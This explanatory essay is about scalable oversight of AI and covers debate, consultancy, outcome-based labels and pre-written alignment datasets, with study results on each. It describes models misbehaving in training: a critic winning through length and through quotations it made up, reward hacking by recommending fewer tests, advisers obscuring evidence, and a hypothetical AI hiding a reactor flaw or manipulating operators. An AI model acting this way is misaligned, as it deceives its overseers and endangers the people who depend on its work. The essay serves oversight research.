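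Human measures of difficulty, such as a question's school grade, had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. A physician who picks easy cases for training may therefore misjudge which cases are easy for the model and how much the hard cases differ from them.

Generalization can greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed for training, but developers still need experts to check whether it worked. Suppose specialists prepare 400 hard test cases and spend 40 hours on each, about as long as physicists took for each CritPt problem. That is 16,000 hours, compared with the earlier low estimate of 100 million hours for expert labels. If the model's accuracy were 80%, the test would measure it to within about four percentage points. But the test could include only cases that specialists can settle in 40 hours, so the developer would have to trust that the result holds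 for harder ones.

### Giving the judge help

A developer can also help people make hard judgments. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that false arguments are easier to expose than to defend. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and half the time that answer is wrong.

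In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people with no expertise in the scientific and technological developments being discussed. About half of them began with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about a narrower claim, such as that US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing supersonic market. Each copy wrote three statements of up to 100 words.

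| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate are statistically significant, but the group in the second row started well below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. By the earlier formula, a label that is right 57.6% of the time carries less than 0.02 bits, about a twentieth of what one of Ouyang's labelers provided. Confidence helped identify the better labels. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments reached that level.

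Model judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate afterward and one disagreed with the other two, it switched to their answer more often if it had been right than if it had been wrong.

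Consulting a single adviser can make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged 65.5% of claims correctly before talking to an adviser who disagreed with them, and 52.6% afterward. Debate led to higher accuracy than consulting a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier work in which many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

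Kenton and colleagues used debate during training, to counter the impersonation and other tricks described above. After the model wrote a solution, a second copy wrote a critique of it, and the smaller model read both and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the rest. Peak accuracy was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% when correct answers supplied the reward. With the judge-only result in place of the supervisor's, the PGR formula gives

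$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the two-point gain. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is valuable.

The critic could also win unfairly. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations from the solution. The researchers expect value judgments to be harder than mathematics, because a judge can't check persuasive arguments against an objective answer.

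Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identifies two conditions for debate to succeed on code and logic problems. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Debate made no difference in two model pairings that did not meet these conditions. Where debate helped, one critique provided most of the benefit, so developers can often skip the longer exchange.

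The best format also depends on how strong the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

If a person still makes every decision, assistance doesn't reduce the number of labels, and it makes each label slower because a debate in Carro's format takes more than two minutes to read. If a model makes the decisions, training needs no human labels, but people who know the right answers have to use a sample of cases to check that Elasky's two conditions hold.

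*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a method that needs only a few human judgments per claim. A person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each of which a false claim has a limited chance of passing. If that chance is at most one half for each check, whatever happened in the earlier ones, a false claim will pass ten checks less than 0.1% of the time. This condition is hard to meet because a model's answers can steer the next question toward something the person is bad at checking. Specialists would have to design the checks and estimate the chance of a false claim passing each one.

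### Waiting for the outcome

A developer could also record a decision, wait, and label it by how it turned out. A weather forecast, for example, can be labeled the next day without an expert. Hindsight also corrects some mistaken approval. Reviewers of finished projects rated AI-generated research ideas almost two points lower than reviewers of the proposals had.

Most decisions that need an expert are harder to judge by their results. As with patient outcomes, the result may arrive after developers have replaced the model, and something other than the decision may have caused it. When a decision applies to everyone, such as a hospital's choice of which antibiotic to prescribe first, there is also no group treated differently at the same time to compare against, unless many hospitals agree to a randomized trial.

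Some outcomes, such as the release of a dangerous virus, are too harmful to allow even once for the sake of a label. If one in 1,000 decisions of a certain kind ends in disaster, a developer has to let about 3,000 of them go ahead to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. On average, three of those will end in disaster.

Recorded outcomes are also subject to Goodhart's law. Doctors record only the complications they find, so a model trained to avoid recorded complications could score well by recommending fewer follow-up tests.

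*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcomes that evaluators would see in hindsight, which avoids waiting for real outcomes and the harm they could cause. The labels are only as accurate as the simulation, so someone has to check that the simulated patients or materials behave like real ones.

Outcomes can replace expert labels when an instrument or a public record provides the result and the cause is clear. In other cases, waiting for outcomes mostly gives experts different work, because they have to design the comparison, account for other causes and decide which results count as good.

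### Writing the judgments in advance

The forum post *Idea: build alignment dataset for very capable models* proposes building a dataset in advance, because its author thinks that by the time developers clearly need one, it will probably be too late to make it. Contributors would invent situations in which an AI has abilities that no person has, describe several things it might do, and rank them. A good AI would ask what people want, explain its plans and their consequences, check often whether to continue, and be honest even when that is annoying. A bad one would leave out important consequences, describe its plans in ways that are technically true but misleading, or manipulate its operators. Because the work could be boring, the author suggests turning it into a game in which players choose the AI's actions and others describe what happens next.

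One commenter objects that people pretending to be a superhuman AI will invent situations very different from those a real one would face, so the developer would still depend on generalization. Contributors can't write down a plan they can't think of, or mark a danger they don't understand.

The descriptions also include facts that people might not be able to discover themselves. If a story says that an AI designed a reactor and hid a flaw in it, anyone can rank that behavior as bad. In practice, people would have only the design, and perhaps nobody could find the flaw. The rankings would be reliable and would teach a model that hiding flaws is wrong, but they wouldn't help anyone notice when the model hides one.

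That could still be useful if the model applies the lesson to its own conduct. Experiments with Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs that resist temptation gave mixed evidence on whether it would. A commenter who worked on such datasets at OpenAI expected them to help with some risks but not others, and recommended building a tiny version first.

The proposal would need few labels from physicians or physicists, since the stories supply the facts that only a specialist could otherwise find. Specialists would instead have to find or plant flaws in real treatment plans and reactor designs, then test whether the trained model reports those flaws when no story reveals them.
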